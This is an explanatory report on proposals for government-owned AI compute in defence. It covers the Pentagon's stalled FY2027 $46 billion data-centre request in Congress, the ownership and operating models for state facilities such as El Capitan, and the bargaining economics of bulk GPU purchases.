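# Government-owned AI compute for defence: buying power, security, energy and concentration

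## What it means for a state to own AI compute

AI compute means the chips, servers, networks, buildings and electrical power used to train and run AI models. Private companies own most of it and either use it themselves or rent it out as cloud services. Armed forces rent from these companies, but they have also run their own supercomputers for decades, mainly to simulate weapons, aircraft and weather. Some governments now propose to own AI compute on a far larger scale. The largest proposal is American. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, now called the Department of War in its own documents) has asked Congress for $29.5 billion in its fiscal 2027 budget for secure data centres and a first set of AI chips for them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*.

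"State ownership" covers several different arrangements. A government can own a building and rent the chips inside it, or own everything and hire a company to run it.

### Clusters, training and inference

The basic component is the GPU (graphics processing unit), a type of chip first designed to draw images on a screen. Drawing images means doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. So does running an AI model, which consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. "GPU" here means any AI chip. One GPU can run a small model, but a large model needs many. To build a GPU cluster, engineers mount GPUs in servers, stack the servers in cabinets, and join the cabinets with a network fast enough for all the chips to work on one problem. An AI data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters, along with storage, electrical equipment and cooling.

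Training makes a model by repeatedly running a large body of text, images or sensor recordings through it, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce that error. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, without changing the weights. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) treats the two as different kinds of spending. Training is infrequent and takes millions of GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour) over weeks or months, while inference is a running cost that recurs with every request. Grogan's wider thesis, that large-scale training no longer gives a company a lasting advantage, is contentious, but the distinction does not depend on it. The distinction also affects what a buyer should build. Training a large model requires thousands of GPUs on one fast network, while inference can be divided more easily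 among smaller sites because each user's request is independent of the others.

Most of the military uses now under discussion are inference. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon is hurrying to fit commercial AI models into battle management, threat detection and supply logistics. Companies have already trained those models, so the military needs enough capacity to run them for all its users, even when every headquarters is using them at once. A military needs to train a model when no commercial one will do. For example, a model that recognises a particular submarine by its sound has to learn from secret recordings, which a navy cannot send to an ordinary commercial data centre. Even then, the work is often fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model on a smaller set of data and takes far fewer GPUs than training from scratch.

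SCOUT, an Army system for AI work, gives some idea of how a military might divide its GPUs between training and inference. It has 22 servers for training with six GPUs each and 128 servers for inference with four each, according to the news page that carries *Two New Supercomputers at AFRL DoD Supercomputing Resource Center*, from the Pentagon's High Performance Computing Modernization Program (HPCMP). That makes 132 GPUs for training and 512 for inference. SCOUT is small and its GPUs are several generations old, so the ratio only hints at what a modern force would want. A military that intended to train its own leading model would need a very different machine.

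### What there is to own

The land, building, power supply, chips, operating software and models in an AI data centre can each have a different owner. A state can keep the land and let a private developer build on it, or own the building and fill it with leased servers. It can also own the chips outright but run a company's model under licence, on terms the company sets.

The model layer is easy to overlook because it isn't physical. A trained model is a file of weights, and whoever has a copy of the file has the model. A government that reaches a model only through a company's online service can lose access if the company changes its policy or goes bankrupt. Grogan argues that a government with the weights on its own machines holds the capability on its own terms. That seems right, but the government can still lose some control later. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, point out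 that a model under national control at the start may pick up outside dependencies through updates, retraining on user feedback and links to external services.

Singh and Sengupta, two researchers at the consultancy Accenture, think of sovereignty in AI as a matter of degree, and they put this into a small mathematical model. A country spends money on four things: data (D), compute (C), models (M) and norms (N), the last meaning that AI systems reflect local languages and values. Each gets a score between 0 and 1, and sovereignty is their weighted sum:

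S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

The weights w reflect a government's priorities and add up to 1. Spending x on compute gives a score of C = 1 − e^(−ax), where a higher a means that each dollar buys more usable capacity. The curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so the tenth billion buys less control than the first. Control over models has an extra term:

M = 1 − e^(−a·x_M) + θ·D·C, with a ceiling of 1

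Here x_M is direct spending on models, and θ measures how much data and compute help each other. Because the extra term multiplies D by C, a programme that is strong in only one of them gains little from it. A country with plenty of chips (C = 0.9) and hardly any usable data (D = 0.1) gets a product of 0.09, while a country with 0.5 of each gets 0.25. Singh and Sengupta chose these curves partly because they are easy to interpret, and they had India and the Gulf states in mind, not armies. The formula can't be used to calculate how much the Pentagon should spend, but it illustrates why government-owned GPUs give a state little control over AI if its data is unusable and its models belong to somebody else.

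### Who owns it and who runs it

One party can own a facility while another runs it, and the US government has abbreviations for the different combinations of owner and operator. Government Executive's *Goodbye to Government* (1996), a guide to outsourcing government computing, placed these combinations on a scale from full state control to full privatisation.

The government-owned, government-operated (GOGO) facility, where the state owns the equipment and its own staff run it, is at one end of the range. The HPCMP comes close. It runs five supercomputing centres for military research, testing and engineering, and is managed by an Army research centre in Vicksburg, Mississippi. The Air Force Research Laboratory operates the centre at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, and the Navy's weather and oceanography command operates another at Stennis Space Center in Mississippi. But pure GOGO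 computing was already vanishing in 1996, and contractors do much of the HPCMP's daily work. BAE Systems, the British defence company, won a five-year, $699 million contract to operate and maintain the centres' systems until 2027, according to ITPro's *BAE Systems lands $699 million US army HPC contract*. Government Executive called owning the machines and hiring outside technicians an "outsourcing partnership", which may be a more accurate label for the programme.

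The HPCMP, the military's research service, has owned little AI hardware. The programme puts its total computing power at more than 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). Two machines it bought for Wright-Patterson, due to enter service in 2026, are mainly for simulating physics and have 165,760 conventional processor cores but only 94 GPUs between them.

In a government-owned, contractor-operated facility (GOCO), the state owns the site and a company or university runs it under contract. The US nuclear weapons laboratories have long been run this way.

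In a contractor-owned, contractor-operated facility (COCO), a company owns and runs everything and the state buys the service, as with ordinary commercial cloud computing. The HPCMP itself uses some commercial cloud. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Parallel Works Wins DoD Contract for HPC Modernization* describes a platform that connects the military centres to commercial clouds for data that is sensitive but not classified. Companies can offer a lot of capacity this way. Eagle, a single Microsoft cloud system with Nvidia GPUs, reached 561 petaflops in the June 2026 list from TOP500 (2026), the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers.

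Commercial classified cloud is a COCO arrangement for secret work. The company builds data centres with no connection to the public internet, runs them with security-cleared staff, and submits them for government approval. Amazon has run such a cloud for American intelligence agencies since 2014. This complicates the argument for ownership, because a state can keep its data secret on hardware it does not own. However, the state cannot decide by itself how much capacity the company builds, or at what price.

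Some projects don't fit neatly into any of these categories. In October 2025 the Department of Energy, its Argonne National Laboratory, Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle agreed to deliver two machines, Solstice with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs and Equinox with 10,000. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* (2025) reported the deal as a public-private partnership. That label doesn't specify who holds each layer, so one has to check them individually.

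### The nuclear laboratories and El Capitan

The practice of hiring contractors to run state laboratories goes back to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that took charge of American nuclear weapons design after the Second World War. The commission wanted the skills of universities and industry without giving up the facilities, so it signed long-term contracts with outside managers. The Department of Energy inherited the practice, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) now oversees three weapons laboratories run this way: Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. According to Lawrence Livermore, the department sets the mission and pays for the work, the laboratory's employees decide how best to do the research, and the contractor supplies the management and the working environment.

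Purchasing law covers this with the "management and operating contract", which applies where the work has to use government-owned or government-controlled facilities. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *17.604 Identifying management and operating contracts* gives three examples: national defence requires it, the agency could not otherwise do its job adequately, or private enterprise is unable or unwilling to use its own facilities. The last condition is hard to apply to AI, since private enterprise is willing to build data centres.

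The University of California ran Livermore from 1952 until October 2007, when a purpose-built company, Lawrence Livermore National Security LLC, took over after a competition. The university is still a partner in the company, alongside the engineering firm Bechtel, the nuclear manufacturer BWXT and the contractor Amentum (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). The laboratory had $3.7 billion in funds in fiscal 2025, including about $2.4 billion for weapons work and $380 million from the Pentagon.

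Livermore's main computer is El Capitan. Since the United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, the laboratories have relied on simulation to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. In August 2019, the NNSA announced a $600 million contract with Cray to build El Capitan, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE’s NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019). The formal buyer was the laboratory's operating company, Lawrence Livermore National Security. Cray reported its fixed-price subcontract with that company in an investor filing that GeekWire reproduced. Hewlett Packard Enterprise bought Cray the same year and finished building the computer.

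El Capitan had 45,056 chips in November 2025, according to Glenn Lockwood's reference page *El Capitan*. Each is an AMD MI300A, which combines a GPU and a conventional processor in one package. The machine drew 29.7 megawatts during its TOP500 test, and its peak demand is nearer 35. It reached 1.809 exaflops, or 1.8 billion billion calculations per second, on that test, which uses the high-precision arithmetic that physics needs. It ranked first until June 2026, when China's LineShine overtook it, and was still second in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). AI models can use less precise arithmetic. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists El Capitan at 16.7 exaflops in June on a benchmark that allows for this, about twice LineShine's figure. So a machine that the state bought for nuclear physics is also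 a large AI computer, though Solstice is due to have more than twice as many chips.

El Capitan is about as fully state-owned as a modern supercomputer gets, but it still depends on outside suppliers. The government owns the site and the electrical plant, which the NNSA enlarged from 45 to 85 megawatts before the machine arrived, adding transmission lines, switches and substations. The electricity comes from the local grid, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). AMD designed the chips. The three weapons laboratories maintain their own operating system, which they built on a commercial version of Linux, and Science & Technology Review's *Introducing El Capitan* (2024) credits Livermore's staff with many of the programs that run on it. That software came out of decades of practice, and a new owner could not buy it along with the chips.

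### The case for ownership and the worries about it

Officials and other supporters of state ownership cite price, secrecy and assured access. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that government-owned infrastructure would "maximize federal buying power", and the budget request contrasts one large, planned portfolio with the "scattered clusters" of GPUs that the department has funded so far. The planned buildings would meet the standard for a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a space accredited for the most closely held intelligence. A government with its own chips would not have to compete with commercial customers for capacity in a crisis, or accept a supplier's rules on what it may do. The worries are about cost, delay and concentration of power. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and an idle GPU costs its owner nearly as much as a busy one. Government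 projects can also run late. The Department of Energy expected delivery of the El Capitan supercomputer in late 2022, and NNSA (2024) announced in November 2024 that it had been verified as the world's fastest computer. Large state holdings of compute would also give power to whoever commands them, or to the few contractors able to run them.

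## The Pentagon's $46 billion request and its path through Congress

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October. The largest part is the $29.5 billion for secure data centres. The request belongs to a $350 billion package, described in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), that the Pentagon wanted on top of an ordinary budget of $1.1 trillion. AI compute makes up 13 per cent of that package, almost as much as munitions at $47.0 billion, and is about 77 times the $600 million contract for El Capitan.

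By late November 2026 Congress had appropriated none of it, and the law that was supposed to carry it looked very unlikely to pass.

### Three budget lines

The Pentagon split the request among three lines, which belong to two offices:

| Budget line | Office | Type of money | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major Equipment, OSD (AI Arsenal) | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Procurement | $29.5 billion |
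| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | Defense Information Systems Agency | Procurement | $4.2 billion |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | Defense Information Systems Agency | Operation and maintenance | $12.3 billion |
| Total | | | $46.0 billion |

Procurement money buys equipment, while operation and maintenance money ("operating money") pays for running costs such as repairs, civilian staff and purchased services. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which operates the military's shared networks, would receive $16.5 billion in total. AI Arsenal comes under the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

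Press reports have put the request at $4.2, $29.5 or $46 billion, largely because of how the budget lines are named. Only the smallest line is titled "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* took its figure from that line in the P-1, the Pentagon's list of everything it wants to procure. The $29.5 billion for AI Arsenal is harder to spot there because it is in a general line for major equipment. DefenseScoop reported that figure from budget papers that describe the initiative by name. The remaining $12.3 billion is operating money, so it doesn't belong in a procurement list. Each of the smaller figures is correct for its own line, but only the overview of the $350 billion package puts the three together.

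A fourth figure that may cause confusion, $30.5 billion, is all the mandatory money on the major equipment line, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026). It consists of AI Arsenal plus $1.0 billion for a National Security Investment Fund, which would invest in manufacturing, energy systems, communications and logistics. DefenseScoop said AI Arsenal's money would also pay for the fund, but the budget book lists the fund as a separate item under a different under secretary.

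In the same package as the $46.0 billion, the Pentagon also asked for $2.4 billion for a classified effort called AI-Enabled Deterrence and $500 million for AI demonstration projects in areas such as intelligence reporting and maintenance. The demonstration projects are partly meant to speed up the building of AI infrastructure, but the Pentagon counts them separately.

### What the money would buy

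The Pentagon would build AI Arsenal's physically hardened, SCIF-standard data centres on several sites at the same time, then install an "initial fleet" of GPUs and AI supercomputers in them. This should bring capacity into service sooner than building the sites one after another, but a design mistake found at the first site may already have been built into the others.

The AI data centres are in a procurement line, although Congress normally pays for military buildings through a separate military construction bill. The $350 billion package has only $407 million in military construction accounts, all of it for a long-range radar facility and smaller homeland defence projects. The data centres would in effect be bought as equipment, so a member of Congress who wanted to examine them site by site would have no list of construction projects to start from.

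The Department of War describes a "strategic training core" supported by regional compute centres inside and outside the continental United States, with some capacity placed alongside the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in each part of the world. Smaller units in containers would go to forces in the field. This layout suits both training, which needs one large cluster, and inference, which can run near its users. A container of GPUs beside a headquarters could also keep working if an enemy cut the link to the United States, though the Pentagon does not make that argument in the overview.

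Despite the word "sovereign", the request would pay for data centres that companies own and run as well as for government-owned compute. The Pentagon calls the planned architecture "hybrid" and says the money would also support "specific contractor owned contractor operated capabilities". The overview has no figure for how much would go to these.

The operating money is the most likely source for such services. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) explains that the military buys most of its command software as a recurring service, paid for from operation and maintenance accounts. If DISA spent all of its $12.3 billion on contractor-run capacity, 27 per cent of the request would go on capacity the state does not own. The actual share is probably lower, because the same account could also pay for technicians, electricity and repairs at government sites. But it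 could also be higher than 27 per cent, because the procurement lines could include some investment in contractor facilities.

The Pentagon calls its current piecemeal buying of GPU clusters "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable", but it does not estimate how much duplication it hopes to remove or how much it expects to save through greater buying power. Whether bulk orders lower the price of GPUs is a separate question.

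The plan may also reach beyond the armed forces. The overview refers to "Joint and Interagency" investment, and a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would support AI throughout the federal government. When DefenseScoop asked about the timeline, the official cited the White House's AI Action Plan, and the article includes no date for any of the data centres.

### Missing quantities, sites and later years

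Despite AI Arsenal's size, its justification takes up only one page in the Department of War's budget book for the Office of the Secretary. The page is headed "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal Strategy Development", an odd title for a purchase of buildings and chips. It may mean that officials were still working out the strategy when they asked for the money, or it may be an outdated label. A code on the page marks the item as "Not Service Ready".

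The cost table has one entry, "AI Infrastructure", which the Pentagon classes as hardware. The quantity and unit cost columns are blank. The table's total is zero because it counts only discretionary money, and AI Arsenal has none. The $29.5 billion appears in a paragraph of remarks underneath. Neither the table nor the remarks give the number of GPUs, a location, a construction schedule or the split between buildings and chips. Without that split, it is hard to tell what the Pentagon would get, since a secure building can outlast several generations of GPUs.

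Secrecy could explain some of this, since a government might not want to publish the addresses of its most sensitive data centres, or a figure from which a rival could estimate their capacity. But for several other programmes in the $350 billion package, including AI-Enabled Deterrence, the Pentagon notes that further details are available at a higher classification. The paragraph on Sovereign AI Infrastructure has no such note. In the budget book, a $5.3 million line for radiological and nuclear defence equipment in fiscal 2026 shows 13 units at an average of $409,000 each, with contract award dates. Two of its entries withhold the contractor's name as classified but still give the quantity and price.

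The overview is just as specific about other purchases, listing 685 Tomahawk missiles for $1.8 billion and five fireboats for $273 million. From those figures, Congress could work out that each fireboat would cost about $55 million and judge whether that price is reasonable. It can't calculate a unit price for AI Arsenal, so it can't check the claim about buying power.

There is also no published estimate of demand. The Senate's draft of the annual defence policy bill would have required a department-wide forecast of AI demand, with the first briefing to Congress on 15 September 2027, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. That would be 17 months after the Pentagon asked for $46 billion. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found similar reporting requirements throughout the Senate's version, and worry in both chambers that the Pentagon was not making good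 use of the flexibility Congress had already granted.

There is no sign of money for AI Arsenal after 2027. Its own page has no columns for later years. The wider major equipment line has projections of $190 million for 2028, $135 million for 2029, $438 million for 2030 and $420 million for 2031, but the Pentagon does not assign any of this to AI Arsenal. Even if it assigned all of it, the four years would total $1.18 billion, or 4 per cent of the initial request. The "to complete" column, for spending beyond 2031, is zero.

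These figures do not show that the Pentagon planned to buy GPUs only once. Budget projections cover discretionary money, and the Pentagon may have meant to work out later costs once it knew what it was getting. The phrase "initial fleet" also suggests that more would follow. But the Pentagon warned Congress about later costs for some other programmes. It described its payments to submarine builders as one instalment of a multi-year investment, and said it expected to buy a second hospital ship in a future budget. It gave no similar warning about AI compute, although replacement chips and electricity are predictable costs.

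### Mandatory funding and its risk

Most of the Pentagon's money is discretionary, meaning Congress grants it each year through appropriations bills. "Mandatory" spending usually refers to programmes such as Social Security, which continue under permanent law without an annual vote. The $350 billion package is mandatory in a different sense, as a one-time sum that was to be included in a budget reconciliation law.

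Reconciliation is a procedure for tax and spending bills that limits Senate debate, so a simple majority can pass them. An ordinary appropriations bill usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, which gives the minority party a say. Through reconciliation, the Republicans could have added $350 billion to the defence budget without any Democratic votes if they had stayed united. They had used the procedure in 2025 to pass Public Law 119-21, which provided extra money for defence, and the administration assumed in its 2027 budget that they could do so again.

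A programme with only mandatory money gets nothing if the reconciliation bill fails, and all three AI lines were in this position. Golden Dome, the planned missile defence system for the United States, was a little safer. The administration requested $17.1 billion of mandatory money and $398 million of discretionary money for it, and House Appropriations Committee Democrats noted that the House spending bill included only the discretionary money. Golden Dome would therefore have had an account and a budget for the year even if reconciliation failed. AI Arsenal, by contrast, was a new item with no discretionary request.

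When Congress is late with its annual spending bills, as it often is, it passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily extends existing funding and generally does not let the Pentagon start new programmes. The DISA procurement line had no funding in 2025 or 2026, as Defence Blog pointed out, and neither did AI Arsenal, so a continuing resolution would have no funding to extend for either.

In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee argued that one-time money is a poor way to pay for things that need steady investment, because companies expand their factories only when they expect orders to continue. The committee was concerned mainly with munitions, for which the administration had requested $43.4 billion of one-time money to begin multi-year contracts. It called this "at best, a contradiction in terms".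 The committee also complained that reconciliation money is slow to use. Almost a year after the 2025 law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of its share to contracts and other obligations.

This criticism applies to some parts of the AI compute request more than others. One-time money suits a building, which is a large single expense, reasonably well. It suits GPUs less well, since the owner will want newer ones within a few years. The $12.3 billion for operating costs is the hardest part to defend against it, because those costs recur every year and the Pentagon proposed to cover the first year's with a law it could not count on Congress to repeat.

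### Committee bills from June to September

Doubts became public within two months of the request. On 10 June 2026, Novelly reported in *'A terrible risk'* (2026) that Senate appropriators thought another reconciliation bill for defence unlikely. The sceptics included senior Republicans, whose votes the plan needed. Appropriators also had an institutional reason to dislike the plan, since reconciliation moves spending out of the annual bills they write.

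House appropriators released their own defence bill at the same time. It provided $1.072 trillion in discretionary money, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), and left the $350 billion for a separate reconciliation bill. It also restored funding for the E-7 Wedgetail radar aircraft after Pentagon leaders signalled that they meant to continue the programme, as Insinna reported in *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (2026).

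The House's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) also followed the president's discretionary request and did not include the $350 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. The NDAA is the yearly law that sets defence policy and approves programmes, but it does not provide funding. Members of both parties had questioned using reconciliation for major technology programmes. Defence officials replied that they would adjust their plans if the money did not come.

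In late June the full House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill by 34 votes to 27, along party lines, MeriTalk reported. By then the bill had gained a passage on scrutiny of data centres proposed for military bases, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026). Private companies have proposed many of these data centres, so scrutinising them is a separate issue from funding AI Arsenal.

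On 24 June the White House made an emergency funding request that briefly seemed to offer another route. It asked Congress for $87.6 billion, of which $67.1 billion was for defence, mainly because of the war with Iran. Lackey found no dedicated funding for AI software in the request. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail on what it would buy. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and discloses the company's interest in the matter, but the figures are still informative about compute. Even if the whole $5.1 billion had gone to data centres and GPUs, it would have covered about a ninth of the $46 billion.

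Congress did not decide on the request over the summer. By 10 August, three of the four committees that handle the defence budget had finished their versions, and only the Senate Appropriations Committee had yet to act, McDougall reported in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026). In September, the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that the NDAA had not passed either.

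### The Senate's November bill

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five spending bills on 16 November, six weeks into the fiscal year they were meant to fund. The defence bill, the committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a draft for the committee to amend. It kept part of the spending planned for reconciliation by moving nearly $69 billion of the administration's request for mandatory money into the ordinary discretionary budget.

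Hardly any of the $69 billion can be for AI compute. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists the largest amounts. New multi-year munitions contracts receive $40.6 billion, which leaves about $28 billion, less than the $29.5 billion for AI Arsenal. Golden Dome receives another $9.4 billion and the F-35 fighter $5.7 billion. A further $5 billion for drones and defences against them also seems to come from the mandatory request. That leaves about $8 billion, which also has to cover several smaller munitions programmes.

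So the Senate bill cannot include AI Arsenal at anything like the size requested, or DISA's $12.3 billion. The arithmetic leaves room for a few billion dollars for something smaller, such as DISA's procurement line. But the committee advertised munitions, missile defence, fighters and drones as its priorities, and it would probably have listed a large AI data centre programme if the bill funded one.

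The committee also had little room to fund the AI request. Its bill comes to $1,072.703 billion, only $25 million less than the administration had requested for the same activities. The committee added about $92 billion for its priorities and had to find that money elsewhere in the budget, partly by paying for several warships in instalments instead of all at once. Adding the full $46 billion for AI would have meant finding half as much again.

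The committee's choice reflected its priorities more than a judgment on whether the government should own GPUs. The committee wrote at length about depleted munitions stocks and the need for predictable orders. AI Arsenal would have competed for funding with missiles that American forces had been firing that year, and it had no sites or quantities to support its request.

### Rogers's statement and the December defence bill

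The administration's remaining hope was the reconciliation bill itself, but Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, dismissed it in November. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quoted him on 19 November as saying that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". His view carried more weight than the appropriators' doubts in June because his committee would normally draft the defence part of such a bill, and he has no interest in protecting the appropriators' authority over spending.

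Rogers left open the possibility of a smaller bill, but said it would have to be "skinnied down" to address the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had created in the defence budget. The Pentagon's comptroller had told House appropriators in May that the Iran operations alone had cost $29 billion so far, a figure the department acknowledged was incomplete. A package on those terms would leave no money for data centres.

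The defence policy bill moved ahead in December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in its text of 8 December, provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a version agreed between House and Senate negotiators. Its procurement title has sections on fighters, destroyers, submarines and armoured vehicles. Its research title includes a trial of automated data security for AI systems and a study of the Pentagon's semiconductor needs. No section heading in either title mentions AI Arsenal, GPUs or government-owned AI data centres. The bill could still authorise spending on them in its funding tables, but the Pentagon would need an appropriation before signing a contract.

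That leaves the Pentagon to find discretionary money for a much smaller programme or ask again in the fiscal 2028 budget, after another year to choose sites and work out how many GPUs it needs. In the meantime, it can keep renting capacity from companies and pay for it from its existing operating accounts.

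## Buying power: what a large state order can gain

The Department of War argued to Congress that government ownership of AI compute "eliminates redundancy, maximizes federal buying power". With more buying power, the government might pay less for each GPU, get it sooner, or win better contract terms. Eliminating redundancy is a separate gain, because avoiding duplicate purchases saves money even without a discount.

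A lower price is the least likely of these gains while chips are scarce. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has other customers ready to pay full price, and the biggest of them spend several times what the Pentagon asked for. The government has a better chance of getting GPUs early, since American law lets it move its orders to the front of the queue. It could also save by sharing GPUs among its commands, though probably less in wartime. None of these gains strictly requires the government to own the GPUs. Its bargaining power depends on whether it places one large order or many small ones, and it can pool its orders for rented capacity too.

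### How bargaining sets a price

A seller will not willingly go below its costs, and a buyer will not pay more than a product is worth to it. A negotiated price falls somewhere in between:

p = c + β(v − c)

Here p is the price, c is the seller's cost per unit, v is the value of a unit to the buyer, and β measures the seller's bargaining strength from 0 to 1. The buyer pays only the seller's cost when β = 0 and the full value when β = 1.

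Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea of c. The company reported a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for the quarter to 25 October 2026, so a product that sold for $100 cost about $25 to make. That figure is an average across all its products and excludes research. Nvidia could in principle give the Pentagon a very large discount and still cover its production costs.

Whether it would do so depends on what each side could do without a deal, which economists call its outside option. A seller with another customer waiting won't accept less than that customer would pay, however low its own costs are. A buyer that could manage with a rival's chip won't pay as much as one with no alternative. The seller's minimum price then replaces c in the formula, and the buyer's maximum replaces v.

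Suppose a GPU costs $25 to make and is worth $180 to the Pentagon, and the buyer and seller have equal bargaining power (β = 0.5). The $180 and the value of β are invented.

| Situation | Seller's minimum | Buyer's maximum | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller has spare chips, buyer has no alternative | $25 | $180 | $102.50 |
| Seller has spare chips, buyer could use a rival's | $25 | $120 | $72.50 |
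| Another customer will pay $100, buyer could use a rival's | $100 | $120 | $110 |

The rival chip lowers the Pentagon's price by $30, but the waiting customer raises it by more than that. In the last row, the Pentagon pays more than the other customer would because it needs the GPU more. In a stricter version of the theory, the waiting customer only sets a minimum price, and the Pentagon pays exactly $100. Either way, the Pentagon gets no discount from the market price.

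Conditions in late 2026 were closest to the last row. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026), which suggests that it expected to sell the products. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its forecast of 2026 capital spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. If a company spending $170 billion a year has to wait, a smaller buyer can't expect much of a discount. Nvidia is also helping its customers raise money. In August it announced partnerships with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, that aim to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, subject to final agreements (NVIDIA, 2026).

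Prices may also rise before the Pentagon has any money to spend. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for its fiscal 2028, which begins around the start of February 2027.

### Why a larger buyer can end up paying more

Large orders get lower prices only under certain conditions. Chipty and Snyder's *The Role of Firm Size in Bilateral Bargaining* (1999), a study of American cable television, shows that the effect of a buyer's size depends on how the seller's surplus changes as it sells more. In their data, the surplus of the companies that supplied programmes grew faster than the number of viewers they reached. Under that condition, two cable operators that merged would bargain from a weaker position than before. Chipty and Snyder concluded that operators were merging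 to become more efficient rather than to gain bargaining power.

The same reasoning applies to costs. Suppose two agencies each want one server, which they value at $40,000, and buyer and seller always split the difference between value and cost. When the agencies bargain separately, each treats the other's purchase as settled, so it bargains over the cost of making the second server. When they bargain together, they bargain over the average cost of both.

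If the first server costs $10,000 to make and the second costs $20,000 because the factory has to pay overtime, each agency pays $30,000 on its own and $27,500 in a joint order, so pooling lowers the price. But if the first costs $20,000 and the second costs $10,000 because the factory has already paid to set up the line, each agency pays $25,000 on its own and $27,500 in a joint order. Pooling raises the price in this case because each agency gives up the advantage of being the extra customer, who is cheaper to supply.

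While GPUs are sold out, pooling orders should have little effect on the price in either direction. The seller's true cost of supplying a GPU is then the price another customer would have paid for it, which is about the same for every GPU in an order unless the order is large enough to disturb the whole market. Without a shortage, the heavy set-up costs of chip production would put a large buyer at a disadvantage.

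### How large the Pentagon would be as a customer

AI Arsenal, at $29.5 billion, would be a big order but not big enough to disturb the market. It equals 8.8 per cent of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue over the four quarters to October 2026, which totalled $334.1 billion. NVIDIA (2026) reported $62.3 billion for the quarter to January 2026, and its May results reported $75.2 billion for the next quarter. Revenue was $89.0 billion in the July quarter and $107.6 billion in the October quarter.

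The real share would be lower, because an unstated part of AI Arsenal's money would pay for buildings. Alphabet, Google's parent company, put about 65 per cent of its third-quarter technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking and 35 per cent into data centres, Fitzgerald reported. On the same split, the Pentagon would spend $19.2 billion on equipment, or 5.7 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. At its October-quarter sales rate, Nvidia takes in that amount in a little over two weeks. Hardened, SCIF-standard buildings would probably take a larger part of the budget than Alphabet's do, leaving less for GPUs.

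The largest technology companies also spend far more. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, compiled their expected capital spending for 2026:

| Company | Capital spending, 2026 | AI Arsenal as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 13% |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | 14% |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | 17% |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | 20% |
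| SpaceX, including xAI | up to $88 billion | 34% |
| All five | up to $828 billion | 3.6% |

The comparison is rough because some of this money goes to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. But these companies also buy every year. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend more in 2027, and Alphabet already has $924 billion of future purchase commitments. The Pentagon has asked for only one year's money, so Nvidia would have more reason to reward these companies for their loyalty. Smith (2026) reported in July, in *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease*, that a single chip purchase under discussion alongside OpenAI's lease of a campus in Ohio could reach $350 billion, almost 12 times as much as AI Arsenal.

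The government could instead get its GPUs through a bigger buyer, such as Amazon. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Amazon and Nvidia plan to deploy 2 million GPUs, and to equip data centres for federal use with 100,000. Amazon negotiates with Nvidia as one of its largest customers, but it would presumably keep some of any discount, so the government would get only part of the benefit.

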